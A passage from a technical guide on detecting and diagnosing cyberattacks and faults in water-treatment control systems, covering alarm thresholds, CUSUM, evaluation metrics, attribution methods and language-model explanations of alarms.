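Some findings should not raise alarms. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a condition that requires a timely response. So drift that the process can tolerate, such as MV101 closing more slowly, belongs on a maintenance list that an engineer reads once a week.

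### From alarms a day to a false-positive rate

Detectors have a false-positive rate, which is a share of moments, while the budget is a number of alarms. The first step in converting one to the other is to count how many decisions the detector makes:

| Time between decisions | Decisions a day | Flagged at 0.1% | Flagged at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 86 | 432 |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 9 | 43 |
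| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 1 in 42 days | 1 in 8 days |

Flagged moments tend to come in runs, because neighbouring scores share most of their data. A 60-second window that moves forward by ten seconds keeps 50 seconds of old readings, and a running sum carries its past with it. If a typical run lasts nine moments and the detector shows each run as one alarm, 43 flagged moments make about five alarms. In general:

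false-positive rate = alarms a day × flagged moments per alarm / decisions a day

For the budget of five, this gives 5 × 9 / 8,640, or about 0.5%. The run length has to be estimated from the plant's own scores because it depends on the window and how the process behaves.

A detector with many separate limits needs a stricter setting for each one to keep its overall alarm rate low. GeCo, for example, keeps one limit for each of SWaT's 48 process values. If each limit independently flagged 0.1% of moments, at least one would flag 4.7% of the time, or about 405 moments a day at ten-second steps. To keep the total at 0.1%, each limit would have to flag only about 0.002% of moments.

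An acceptable average can also include periods with more alarms than operators can handle. In one of Hollifield's examples, a system averaged 138 alarms a day for a week, which was within the target. But 118 of the alarms came in one 40-minute flood and 134 in a 30-minute one. If operators can handle ten alarms every ten minutes, they probably missed 182 of these. Similarly, a detector with a 0.5% alarm rate could flag every moment of an operating mode that lasts seven minutes a day. If that mode is the daily filter cleaning, staff will learn within a week to ignore the detector during cleaning, which is also when a cleaning valve is most likely to stick.

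Another common nuisance is chattering, where an alarm repeatedly starts and stops because the score hovers around its limit. Hollifield's company found that chattering caused 52% of all alarms in 15 projects at power plants. The usual fix is to add a short delay before the alarm starts or ends, together with a deadband, so that the alarm ends only when the score falls to a second, lower value.

### Limits from the spread of normal scores

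The simplest limit is a percentile. The engineer runs the model on a normal stretch that it did not train on, sorts the scores and picks the value that only a share α of them exceed. A week of scores taken every ten seconds contains 60,480 scores, so about 60 lie above the limit when α is 0.1%. Those 60 could all come from one unusual ten-minute period, which would then set the limit by itself. The engineer should therefore check how many separate events the top scores come from.

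A percentile also cannot go below a rate of 1/N, where N is the number of scores. Extreme-value fitting gets round this by estimating the shape of the tail and extending it:

1. Choose a starting threshold *u* that is high but that plenty of scores exceed, such as the 98th percentile.
2. Take the excesses, the amounts by which the scores above *u* exceed it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Its scale σ describes how large the excesses are, and its shape ξ how slowly the tail dies away. The share of excesses larger than *y* is (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).
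4. Calculate the limit for the wanted rate α, where Nᵤ is the number of excesses:

limit = *u* + (σ/ξ) × [(αN/Nᵤ)^(−ξ) − 1]

When ξ is 0, the limit becomes *u* + σ ln(Nᵤ/(αN)). If the week of scores gives *u* = 2.0, about 1,210 excesses and σ = 0.5, the limit at a rate of 0.1% is 3.50 when ξ is 0 and 3.75 when ξ is 0.1, a small difference. At 0.001%, which is below 1/N, the limits are 5.80 and 7.69. An estimate of ξ can easily be off by 0.1 when the excesses come from only a few dozen separate events, so a limit for such a low rate is partly a guess. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which uses this kind of limit, tests it only at 1% and 0.1%.

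*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes a compromise in choosing the starting threshold: setting it too high leaves too few scores above it for a stable fit, while setting it too low lets ordinary scores distort the tail. *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) follows earlier advice to start at the 98th percentile and aim for a rate between 0.1% and 0.001%.

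Siffer, Fouque and colleagues adapted the method to live data in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, and others call their version SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold). As *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024) explains, a score above the limit raises an alarm and stays out of the fit. A score between *u* and the limit updates the fit without raising an alarm. This updating suits a plant whose noise changes, but a fault that grows slowly enough can also raise the limit meant to detect it.

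*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) restrains such movement by refitting only when there are at least 30 excesses and by capping changes to the limit at 5% per time window. This prevents jumps, but a limit that rises 5% every window still doubles within 15 windows.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration offers a guarantee without assuming any shape for the scores. The engineer takes *n* scores from a normal period, sorts them from low to high, and uses the one at position *k* as the limit:

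*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a rate α of 0.1% and 999 scores, *k* is 999, so the limit is the largest score. With at least 999 scores, the chance that a new normal score exceeds the limit is at most α. No finite limit can guarantee this with fewer scores.

The guarantee holds only if past and future normal scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Ageing equipment and seasonal demand break this condition, and scores from the same day resemble each other more than they resemble scores from the next month. The guarantee also applies only on average across normal operation, so a rare operating mode could produce all the false alarms.

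Koistinen and colleagues used a simplified version on SWaT. They scored the increase in the model's error from one ten-second step to the next, ignored decreases, and set the limit at the 99.9th percentile of a calibration period, which allows roughly one false alarm every three hours. They could not hold the false alarm rate below 0.1% with a six-day baseline. They set aside a tenth of the six days for calibration, which gives about 5,200 scores, and only five of those lie above a 0.1% limit.

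Scoring increases in error helps staff tell attacks apart, because one that shifts a reading and leaves it there raises a single alarm when it starts, while one that spreads through the plant keeps raising new alarms. However, an error that grows very slowly never produces a large increase, so this score is a poor choice for a gauge that is losing its calibration.

### CUSUM, worked by hand

All the limits so far judge one score at a time. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the running sum that Wolsing and colleagues use in GeCo, with a separate sum for each process value:

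sum(*t*) = max(0, sum(*t*−1) + |residual(*t*)| − allowance)

The allowance is again the mean size of normal residuals plus one standard deviation, and the limit is about 1.5 times the highest sum in the normal record.

For the level in T101, keep the allowance of 0.28 mm and assume a highest normal sum of 1.2 mm, which makes the limit 1.8 mm. From the fourth second, an intruder raises the LIT101 reading by 1 mm every second:

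| Second | Size of residual (mm) | Minus allowance | Sum | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.18 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.35 | +0.07 | 0.07 | No |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 1.10 | +0.82 | 0.82 | No |
| 5 | 0.90 | +0.62 | 1.44 | No |
| 6 | 1.00 | +0.72 | 2.16 | Yes |

The alarm comes in the third second of the attack. If the reading climbed by 0.5 mm a second, the sum would grow by about 0.22 mm a second and the alarm would take eight or nine seconds. At 0.3 mm a second the alarm would take about a minute, and below roughly 0.27 mm a second the sum would not grow at all.

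The sum also needs a cap. Without one, it would reach about 430 mm after a ten-minute attack at 1 mm a second. Normal residuals average 0.16 mm, so the sum would then fall by only 0.12 mm a second and the alarm would last another hour. GeCo caps the sum at the limit plus a multiple of the allowance. Wolsing and colleagues chose a multiple of about 6 for SWaT, which here gives a cap of 3.5 mm, so the alarm stops within about 15 seconds of the attack ending.

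GeCo adds up the sizes of the residuals, so noise accumulates too, and the allowance must be large enough to offset it. A common alternative keeps two sums of signed residuals, one for upward errors and one for downward errors. Noise then mostly cancels out, so a smaller allowance is enough and the sums can detect smaller changes, but any constant bias in the model also accumulates.

No choice of method removes the cost of small changes. Penacho Riveiros, Barreau and Bastianello (2026), in *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio*, analyse a detector that compares a normal model with a slightly altered one by how well each explains the measurements. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the chance of picking the wrong model is approximately

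Φ(−*d*√N / 2√2)

Here N is the number of independent measurements, *d* is the statistical distance between the two models, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Reducing the error to 5% takes about 2,200 measurements when *d* is 0.1 and about 8,700 when *d* is 0.05. A change half as large therefore takes four times as long to detect, which at one measurement every ten seconds means a day instead of six hours.

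### Testing forward in time

A limit that gives an alarm rate of 0.1% on the calibration data may give a quite different rate next month. This can only be checked on later data, with the model and limits frozen beforehand. Koistinen and colleagues used the first 80% of their data for training, the next 10% for calibration and the last 10% for testing. They also calculated the scaling of each sensor from the training data alone, so that no information from later data leaked into the model.

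The first part of a plant's test is to run the detector silently on normal operation and count the alarms. The length of the run limits how precisely the count measures the alarm rate. If the true rate is three a day, a week should produce about 21 alarms, give or take five, which is enough to rule out six a day but not four. If a run of *D* days produces no alarms, the true rate is below 3/*D* a day, with 95% confidence. GeCo raised no false alarms on WADI, but the data covered only 48 hours, so the true rate could still be 1.5 a day. To show that a detector raises less than one false alarm in six months, an engineer would need 18 months without any.

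The second part is to insert disturbances into copies of the same later data, in sizes from trivial to dangerous. Blakely's four severity levels give a scale:

- within the channel's ordinary variation
- beyond anything on record but inside the permitted range
- close to the edges of that range
- outside the range, where the plant's existing limit alarms should respond too

For T101, the engineer might simulate offsets of 5, 20 and 100 mm in LIT101, ramps of 1 mm a second and 1 mm a minute, a frozen reading, and a leak. The engineer should start each disturbance at many different times, including while the tank is filling, while it is emptying and while P102 is running. For the frozen reading, the engineer should also recalculate the flows as if the controller had kept valve MV101 shut.

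The delay before an alarm matters as much as detection itself. If LIT101's reading freezes at 790 mm and P101 pumps continuously, the tank empties in 33 minutes, so an alarm after five minutes leaves time to act. In tests by Koistinen and colleagues, the delay ranged from almost none for an attack on a chemical analyser to about 38 minutes for an attack on T301's level gauge.

A detector can catch an attack by chance, especially a long one. If it checked the process every ten seconds and flagged 0.1% of checks at random, it would have a 6% chance of hitting a ten-minute attack and a 97% chance of hitting a ten-hour one. When Koistinen and colleagues ran their model on summaries of network traffic, it caught nine attacks on SWaT, but the alarms consistently pointed to the wrong controllers, and the researchers concluded that the hits were chance. Evaluators can guard against this by measuring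 how often the detector raises an alarm in undisturbed stretches as long as the attacks, and by checking that each alarm points to the right equipment.

### Why published scores mislead

Many papers report F1 after point adjustment. If a detector flags even one moment of an attack, the adjustment counts the whole attack as flagged. Take 1,000 moments, of which 100 belong to one attack. One program flags 1% of moments at random. A working detector notices the attack late and keeps its alarm on a little too long:

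| | Random flags | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack moments flagged, of 100 | 1 | 60 |
| Normal moments flagged, of 900 | 9 | 15 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| F1 after point adjustment | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The random program scores higher after the adjustment, and it has a 63% chance of hitting such an attack at least once. Similar steps can have other names. For example, *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies a "segment-level adjustment" after SPOT has set the limit. Anyone comparing methods should ask for the scores calculated before any such step.

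Ordinary F1 has a different fault. It counts individual moments, so long attacks get more weight. If one attack lasts 400 moments and twelve others last 50 each, a detector that flags all of the long attack and nothing else scores 0.57. A detector that raises a ten-moment alarm at the start of each attack scores only 0.23, although an operator would much prefer it. On SWaT, a single attack accounts for more than 40% of the attack moments. An autoencoder that Koistinen and colleagues tested caught only 5 attacks and still scored 0.72, close to the 0.77 of their own model, which caught 15.

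Time-aware scores such as eTaF1 count events instead. Recall goes attack by attack, giving credit for catching each one and further credit for how much of it the alarms cover, and then averages over the attacks. Precision treats the alarms in a similar way. In a simplified version of the recall, an attack earns half a point once alarms cover a tenth of it, plus up to half a point for the share covered. The detector that found only the long attack then gets 0.08, and the one with thirteen short alarms gets 0.55, even though it earns nothing for the long attack. The SWaT results of Wolsing and colleagues contain similar reversals:

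| Detector | F1 | eTaF1 | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 0.779 | 0.523 | 75.0% |
| TABOR | 0.779 | 0.273 | 55.6% |
| PASAD | 0.446 | 0.075 | 44.4% |
| Seq2SeqNN | 0.175 | 0.449 | 75.0% |

SIMPLE and TABOR tie on F1, but SIMPLE caught far more attacks. PASAD beats Seq2SeqNN on F1 but falls well behind on the other two measures. eTaF1 is closer to what an operator would notice, but it gives long alarms higher scores than short ones and doesn't account for the delay or the number of alarms a day.

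A model's score also depends on its alarm limit. Koistinen and colleagues first chose the limit that gave their model its best F1 on labelled attacks, and with it the model flagged 0.4% of normal moments. When they switched to the conformal limit, which needs only normal data, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.03 because most alarms lasted only a moment. However, the model then flagged only 0.1% of normal moments and caught 20 attacks instead of 15. For five of the 20, the alarm pointed to the wrong part of the plant.

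## Finding the cause of an alarm

After an alarm, somebody has to find out which part of the plant caused it. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect these systems about how they handle alarms and why few plants use AI for the task. Practitioners often had more trouble with the work that follows detection, such as diagnosis, than with detection itself. The interviewers recommend building AI tools for this later work.

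The interviews also revealed barriers to adoption, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. An earlier poster by Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) lists regulatory requirements as another barrier. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common each barrier is, but limited data collection also makes diagnosis harder. For example, if the historian does not store the controller's commands, operators cannot tell from its records whether MV101 stayed shut because it jammed or because the controller never sent the command to open.

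Plant staff can trace an alarm to its cause in two ways. They can calculate an attribution, which ranks the sensors and actuators by how much each contributed to the alarm, or they can use a readable model and check which equation or rule failed.

### Contribution plots and smearing

The simplest attribution method ranks readings by raw error, largest first. With PCA, engineers draw a contribution plot, a bar chart of each sensor's share of the squared prediction error (SPE).

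Such a chart can make a healthy sensor look faulty, an effect engineers call smearing. For example, flow meters A and B measure the same water leaving tank T101. The true flow is 2.0 m³ per hour, which A reads correctly, while B reads 1.9. The PCA model has learned only that the two meters agree, so it reconstructs both readings as 1.95. A then appears 0.05 too high and B 0.05 too low, and each accounts for half of the SPE.

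While the valve MV101 is shut, the fall in the tank's level gives a third reading of the outflow, which helps to single out B. Suppose this reading normally agrees with the meters as closely as they agree with each other. PCA then rebuilds all three readings as about 1.97, and B's share of the SPE rises to 67%, although the two healthy readings still contribute 17% each.

A refinement called reconstruction-based contribution replaces one reading at a time with the value that best fits the others, and measures how far the squared prediction error (SPE) falls. With three meters on the same flow and a fault in B, replacing B's reading removes all of the SPE, while replacing A's removes only a quarter of it. With two meters, replacing either reading removes all of it, so no calculation can identify the faulty meter and someone has to measure the flow independently.

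Besides the smearing caused by the arithmetic, disturbances spread physically. If an attacker freezes the LIT101 reading until the tank runs empty, the flow through FIT201 stops and the level in tank T301 starts to fall. Both readings are truly abnormal. A ranking by raw error could then easily put them above the frozen gauge, because it orders readings by the size of their errors, not by when they became abnormal.

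### SHAP and gradients

Other attribution methods measure how much each input contributed to the model's output. Researchers developed many of them for image recognition, where they show which pixels led a model to label a picture "goldfinch". In plants, one reason to explain a model's output is to earn operators' trust. According to *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* in Communications of the ACM, researchers at the University of Bristol added explanations to a machine-learning approach to encourage operators to adopt it.

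SHAP, the best-known method, takes its formula from game theory. It starts with typical values for all readings and switches them to their measured values one at a time. Each reading's contribution is the change in the score when its measured value comes in, averaged over all possible orders:

contribution = average of [score with the measured value − score with the typical value]

A saliency map uses the gradient instead, which is how fast the score changes when one reading changes by a tiny amount.

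The two meters show how far the methods can disagree. Let *a* and *b* be the readings of A and B, in standard deviations from their mean. The SPE is then (*a* − *b*)²/2. Meter B reads 0.1 too low in both rows of the table, and only the true flow differs:

| True flow | A reads | B reads | Contribution plot | Saliency map | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | A and B equal | A and B equal | All B |
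| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | A and B equal | A and B equal | All A |

SHAP is right in the first row. In the second, B shows its average value, so replacing B's typical value with its measured value changes nothing, and SHAP assigns the whole error to the healthy meter. Starting from many normal readings instead of one average reduces this effect, but the result still depends on which readings count as typical.

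### The main test of attribution methods

The most thorough controlled test of these methods on plant data is Fung, Zeng and Bauer's *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), which points out that earlier studies had used very few attacks. One used ten of the more than thirty attacks in the SWaT dataset and traced eight to the right component by looking at a few of the largest errors. Another tested SHAP on two attacks.

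Fung and colleagues assembled 156 manipulations of a single sensor or actuator. Of these, 43 came from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from a Tennessee Eastman simulator that they modified for the purpose. They trained five detectors:

- AR, which predicts each variable from its own last ten values
- PASAD, one of the detectors in the comparison with GeCo
- a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns over time
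- an LSTM and a GRU, a simpler network of the same kind

For each manipulation that a detector caught, all variables were ranked by raw error at the first alarm, and the position of the manipulated variable was recorded on a scale from 0 (top of the list) to 1 (bottom). A random order would give an average of about 0.5.

| Detector | Manipulations caught | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | Average rank |
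|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

The paper's text gives lower counts for PASAD and the GRU, but the percentages fit the numbers above. With SWaT's 51 variables, an average rank of 0.141 to 0.187 means that an operator going down the list would find the manipulated device at about the seventh to tenth entry. AR and PASAD did worst, probably because they model each variable alone. When a valve closes and the flow behind it drops, they cannot link the drop to the valve.

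Fung and colleagues then tried eight attribution methods on the three neural networks. Besides SHAP and saliency maps, these included LIME and LEMNA, which make many small changes to the input and fit a simple model to the results, and counterfactuals, which replace individual readings with normal ones and measure how the error changes. The other three were variants of the saliency map, and none beat the original. SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA performed best on a synthetic benchmark, but at the moment of a real alarm, all three ranked the manipulated device lower on average than raw error did.

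### Why the timing matters

The networks take the last 50 readings as input. If the alarm comes five seconds into an attack, 45 of those readings are normal, which leaves the attribution little evidence of the attack. If it comes much later, the rest of the plant has had time to react. In one SWaT attack, an intruder raised the reading of a chemical analyser, AIT504, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The error on AIT504 alone was too small to trigger an alarm. The GRU network raised an alarm more than 100 seconds later, after other readings had also changed.

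To measure the effect, Fung and colleagues repeated the calculation with a window that began exactly when the attack did. They could also apply this window to attacks that the detector had missed. The table gives the average rank for the CNN, where lower is better:

| Ranking method | At the first alarm | At the first alarm, if at least 50 seconds into the attack | Window starting with the attack | Same window, attacks the detector missed |
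|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

Early alarms accounted for most of the loss in diagnostic accuracy. About half of the CNN's alarms came within the first 50 seconds, and for these LEMNA's average rank was 0.388, not much better than chance. Plants otherwise want fast detection, so the best time to detect an anomaly differs from the best time to diagnose its cause.

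The last column is the most useful for a plant. LEMNA located manipulations that the detector had missed about as well as those it had caught. Ranking by raw error could not do this, because an error too small to raise an alarm is also too small to stand out. An engineer who suspects that something went wrong on a particular day can therefore run LEMNA on the historian's records, trying several start times. During a live alarm nobody knows when the attack began, so the figures for the ideal window are an upper bound on what an operator would see.

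### On/off devices and small changes

Results also depended on the kind of device. The next table again gives average ranks for the CNN, with the window starting at the attack:

| Ranking method | Sensors | Actuators with a continuous range | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

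The failure on on/off devices is serious because most valves and pumps in a water plant, including MV101 and P101, are on/off devices. Fung and colleagues think the methods fail on them because they treat the states as ordinary numbers. A gradient, for instance, measures the effect of moving MV101 from 1 to 1.01, a state the valve cannot have.

The excellent figures for actuators with a continuous range deserve some caution because most of those devices were probably in the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which supplied 33 of the 60 actuator manipulations. In the past, detectors have looked better on simulated data than they really were. The simulated manipulations also changed one device at a time. Across all the data, LEMNA's average rank on the CNN was 0.070 when an attack changed one device and 0.252 when it changed several.

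Small manipulations were harder to trace with every method, so attribution works best on large disturbances, which operators could often locate without help. An attacker can make attribution even less reliable by changing several devices at once or by changing them stealthily.

### Combining methods

Raw error worked better on sensors and at the time of the alarm, while the other methods worked better on actuators and with a well-timed window. Fung and colleagues therefore added three scores together, each scaled to a comparable size:

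- for a sensor: raw error + saliency + LEMNA
- for an actuator: raw error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

The combination gave the lowest average rank in the study with a weight β of 2.5, when calculated 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. It beat each method alone at most moments and for all three networks. The group chose β using the same attacks on which it measured the result, so the gain at a new plant should be smaller. But the best weights lay between 1.5 and 3.25 on all three datasets, so the exact value does not seem to matter much. A delay of 25 to 50 seconds matters little when an operator needs about ten minutes to respond.

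### How accurate a list has to be

No method put the right device first in even half the cases, so Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners whether an imperfect list would still help. They showed each of them sample lists for a SWaT attack and varied both the length and the miss rate, meaning how often the manipulated device would be absent from the list. The practitioners rated each combination from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful):

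| Devices shown | Low miss rate | Medium miss rate | High miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.86 (20%) | 2.00 (40%) | 1.29 (70%) |
| 5 | 4.14 (10%) | 2.57 (30%) | 1.57 (50%) |
| 10 | 4.29 (5%) | 2.86 (20%) | 1.57 (40%) |
| 20 | 4.43 (5%) | 3.14 (10%) | 2.14 (30%) |
| All 34 | 2.43 (0%) | – | – |

The medium column roughly matches the combined method on SWaT, and the high column matches raw error. Fung and colleagues conclude that the combined method would be moderately useful and that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 devices.

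The practitioners' ratings can also be read as a preference for the shortest list that rarely leaves out the manipulated device. Five miss rates appear twice in the table, and in four of these pairs the shorter list scored as high or higher. At a 10% miss rate, for example, a list of five devices scored 4.14 and a list of twenty scored 3.14. Ranking devices by raw error at the time of the alarm falls far short of this standard. With the CNN, the ten devices with the largest error did not include the manipulated one 32% of the time.

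Seven people is a very small sample, and few of them were control-room operators. Their roles included security engineer, consultant, chief information security officer and supervisor of unmanned-vehicle control. Some of their comments are more useful than the averages. Three complained that false alarms led to "wild goose chases", and two said that alarms came with too little context to trace a cause. They would use an attribution to decide which test to run next or which written procedure to consult.

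### Attention graphs

Some newer detectors produce an explanation as part of their normal calculation. The detector built by Koistinen and colleagues attaches a graph to every alarm. Arrows in the graph show which devices the network gave most weight to when it predicted the anomalous ones. The researchers compared the graphs with SWaT's documentation and published maps of cause and effect. Of 20 alarms on process data, 15 identified the attacked device or one directly affected by it, and 12 had causal links that were right or partly right. On network traffic, the figures were 15 and 14 out of 22, but those alarms could only identify a controller, not a particular valve or gauge.

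Koistinen and colleagues judged the links themselves and say they are not experts on the plant, so these figures are less reliable than the rankings in the 2024 test. They also found that when a disturbance spreads, the alarm often starts away from the source of the disturbance. One SWaT attack raised the reading of DPIT301, which measures the pressure drop across the filter membranes. The first large errors came from other devices, and the detector identified DPIT301 only after seven or fourteen minutes (the paper gives both figures).

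Without guidance, the graphs also linked pumps and valves that happen to switch together but have no physical connection. Koistinen and colleagues removed these links by giving the network a rough plan of the plant that treats all devices in the same stage as connected. They warn that enforcing such a plan strongly can hide real connections between distant stages. In the DPIT301 attack, for example, the disturbance reached the flow meter FIT601 three stages away, and a plan that connected only neighbouring stages would have excluded this link.

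For any of these methods, an explanation can be faithful to the model and still be wrong about the plant. Koistinen and colleagues describe an explainer called KEC, whose developers measured how well it preserves the behaviour of a graph network trained on SWaT. A high score means the engineer can learn from the explanation why the network raised the alarm, but if the network learned a coincidence, the explanation will reproduce it.

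### Diagnosing with a readable model

In GeCo, every process value has its own equation and running sum, so each alarm is tied to a particular sensor or actuator. Wolsing and colleagues add a map in which each process value is a point, and a line joins two points when one value appears in the other's equation. LIT101 is therefore linked to FIT101 and FIT201. During an alarm, the operator can see on the map which process values are abnormal.

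Wolsing and colleagues illustrate this with the same DPIT301 attack. GeCo raised alarms for DPIT301 and for LIT401, the level gauge on the tank that follows the filters. An operator who compares predicted and measured values finds that DPIT301 reads much higher than its equation predicts, which matches what the attacker did.

Across all attacks on four datasets, GeCo's alarms were on average 0.5 links from the attacked point, and often exactly on it. This is a strong result, but the measure leaves out process values with no links, such as the backup pump P102, because their distance from the rest is infinite. Distances are also short on a map with 48 values and up to three inputs each, where two values picked at random are probably only two or three links apart. Some links may also come from inputs that improved the fit without having a physical meaning, so linked values are not always neighbours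 in the plant.

An equation can also narrow the search further than a ranking can. Suppose that the alarm is on LIT101. The equation has only three instruments in it, and each possible cause leaves its own pattern of residuals as the tank fills and empties. The table gives the residual (measured minus predicted) in millimetres per second, for an inflow of 2.5 m³ per hour and an outflow of 2.0:

| Cause | Valve open, pump off | Valve shut, pump on | Nothing flowing |
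|---|---|---|---|
| Tank leaks 0.05 mm per second | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| FIT101 reads 5% low | +0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| FIT201 reads 5% low | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| LIT101 frozen | −0.49 | +0.39 | 0 |

As with the slow leak earlier, most of these values show up only when the engineer adds them up over a whole phase of the cycle. For example, a residual of −0.02 mm per second becomes a gap of 14 mm in 12 minutes, which is easy to see. The table therefore helps the engineer find the cause after a slower check has raised the alarm. The engineer can work out each row by hand, but has nothing comparable to calculate from with a neural detector.

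### Six engineers and four alarms

Wolsing and colleagues also tested whether people could use GeCo's alarms. They interviewed six engineers for about 35 minutes each, explained how the tank works, and showed them four alarms in random order, three from real attacks on the tank and one false. The engineers had to explain what had happened and how they would respond, and the researchers compared their answers with the official descriptions of the attacks.

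Six engineers each examined three attacks, and they misread only one of the 18 cases. Three of the six recognised the false alarm, and two more said they could not find an attack. All six proposed sensible next steps, such as checking the real water level or switching pumps and valves to see whether the level responded. Three asked whether they could try GeCo at their own sites.

These results are encouraging, but six people are too few to prove much. The same six people looked at the same three attacks, so the 18 cases were not independent. Even if they had been, 17 correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from 73% to almost 100%. For the false alarm, three out of six is compatible with a rate from 12% to 88%.

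The group recruited participants through its professional and personal contacts, and none of the participants worked in water treatment. It chose the tank because people can understand it quickly, so the study cannot show how well engineers would interpret an alarm from a chemical dosing stage. The study also had no comparison group. Engineers given raw-error rankings or plain graphs of the tank's readings might have done as well on such a simple process.

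Attacks caused three of the four alarms, whereas almost every alarm in a real plant will have another cause. Recognising a false alarm is therefore the skill operators will need most often, but the evidence for it is the weakest. One participant argued that people who run a plant would know whether the behaviour was expected. This is plausible, and a study with a plant's own staff could test it.

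### Explanations written by a language model

A large language model can turn a detector's output into a sentence or two of plain text. Kampourakis and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini and their own detector, which uses hand-written rules. The model receives a summary of which rules the sensor readings broke, how long the violations lasted and which kinds of process they affected, such as flow or level. It does not receive the readings themselves. Its output is an explanation, a confidence estimate and, where possible, the stage of the attack. The explanation must cite the rules it relies on by number, so that an operator can check them.

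The explanation does not affect the alarm, which is sensible because an error in the text cannot suppress a detection. The model takes one to two seconds to answer. To limit cost, the system calls it only when the anomaly score reaches 0.60, then waits at least 60 time steps before calling it again.

Those settings suit HAI better than BATADAL. On HAI, the alarm limit is also 0.60, and 60 steps last one minute. On BATADAL, the alarm limit is 0.25, so an alarm with a score of 0.4 gets no explanation. Because BATADAL's readings are hourly, the 60-step wait after each explanation lasts two and a half days. A plant using this method should base both settings on its own alarm limit and sampling interval.

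The larger problem is that nobody has measured whether the explanations are right. Kampourakis and colleagues read them and found them generally consistent with the evidence, and less confident when the evidence was weak. They had no dataset with labelled causes or attack stages, so they could not count how many explanations were correct. The paper gives one example, from an attack on HAI. The readings broke one rule about flow and tank level and another about an actuator's state, and the model concluded that a "potential integrity attack" was affecting the process.

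That conclusion was correct, because the example came from a known attack. But a leaking tank with a sticking valve would break the same two rules. Given the same summary, the model could not tell these faults from an attack, and might well describe them as one. Even if the model cites the rules, an operator can confirm that the readings broke them and still have no evidence for the cause the model named.

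Language models have done badly on ambiguous evidence, as in the tests on oil-well data. A wrong cause in fluent prose may also do more harm than a wrong ranking, because an operator has reason to keep looking when given a list of ten devices but may stop after reading a well-written paragraph that names one cause.

To reduce the risk, the model could list every cause that fits the broken rules and the check that would tell them apart. For T101, it might write that the level does not match the flows, that a leak or a faulty meter could explain this, and that the operator should look at the level while the valve is shut and the pump is off. Engineers could prepare the table of causes in advance, so that the model only has to present it clearly.

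### Explaining afterwards or reading the model

The best-known case against explaining opaque models after the fact is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin argues that such an explanation is a second, simpler model that cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, people could use it and discard the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot know which. Rudin adds that when the data consist of meaningful variables, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.

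Process data fit that description, since every column is a level, a flow or the state of a device. The evidence from plants also mostly supports Rudin. GeCo detected more SWaT attacks than the neural network that Wolsing and colleagues tested, and its alarms were close to the attacked point. Attributions for neural detectors left out the right device in about 30% of cases, even when they listed ten entries. However, these results come from different attacks and measures, and no study has yet compared interpretable models with attributions for neural detectors on the same alarms with the same people.

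The opposing argument is that an attribution only has to shorten the search, not explain the whole model. Practitioners in the 2024 survey rated short lists highly when the lists seldom missed the cause. A readable model often produces a list of suspects too. When the balance for T101 fails, the equation alone cannot distinguish a leak from a bad meter, so the operator still has to check. Some processes have no good readable model, for example because an important flow has no meter, as on WADI.

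The best way to explain an alarm depends on how the plant uses the explanation. An operator who must decide within minutes whether to shut a pump needs a reason for the alarm that they can verify, which favours equations and rules. For an engineer going through last week's records to decide which gauge to inspect first, a ranking that is right two times out of three saves work and does little harm when it is wrong.

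A plant that wants a neural detector can check how accurate its attributions are before relying on them. Engineers know which device they altered in each disturbance they insert to test the alarm limit, so they can also count how often that device appears among the first five, separately for sensors and for on/off devices. The survey gives a rough standard: practitioners rated a list of five at 4.14 when it missed the cause 10% of the time, and at 2.57 when it missed 30% of the time.

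## Deciding whether the model is out of date, and which part

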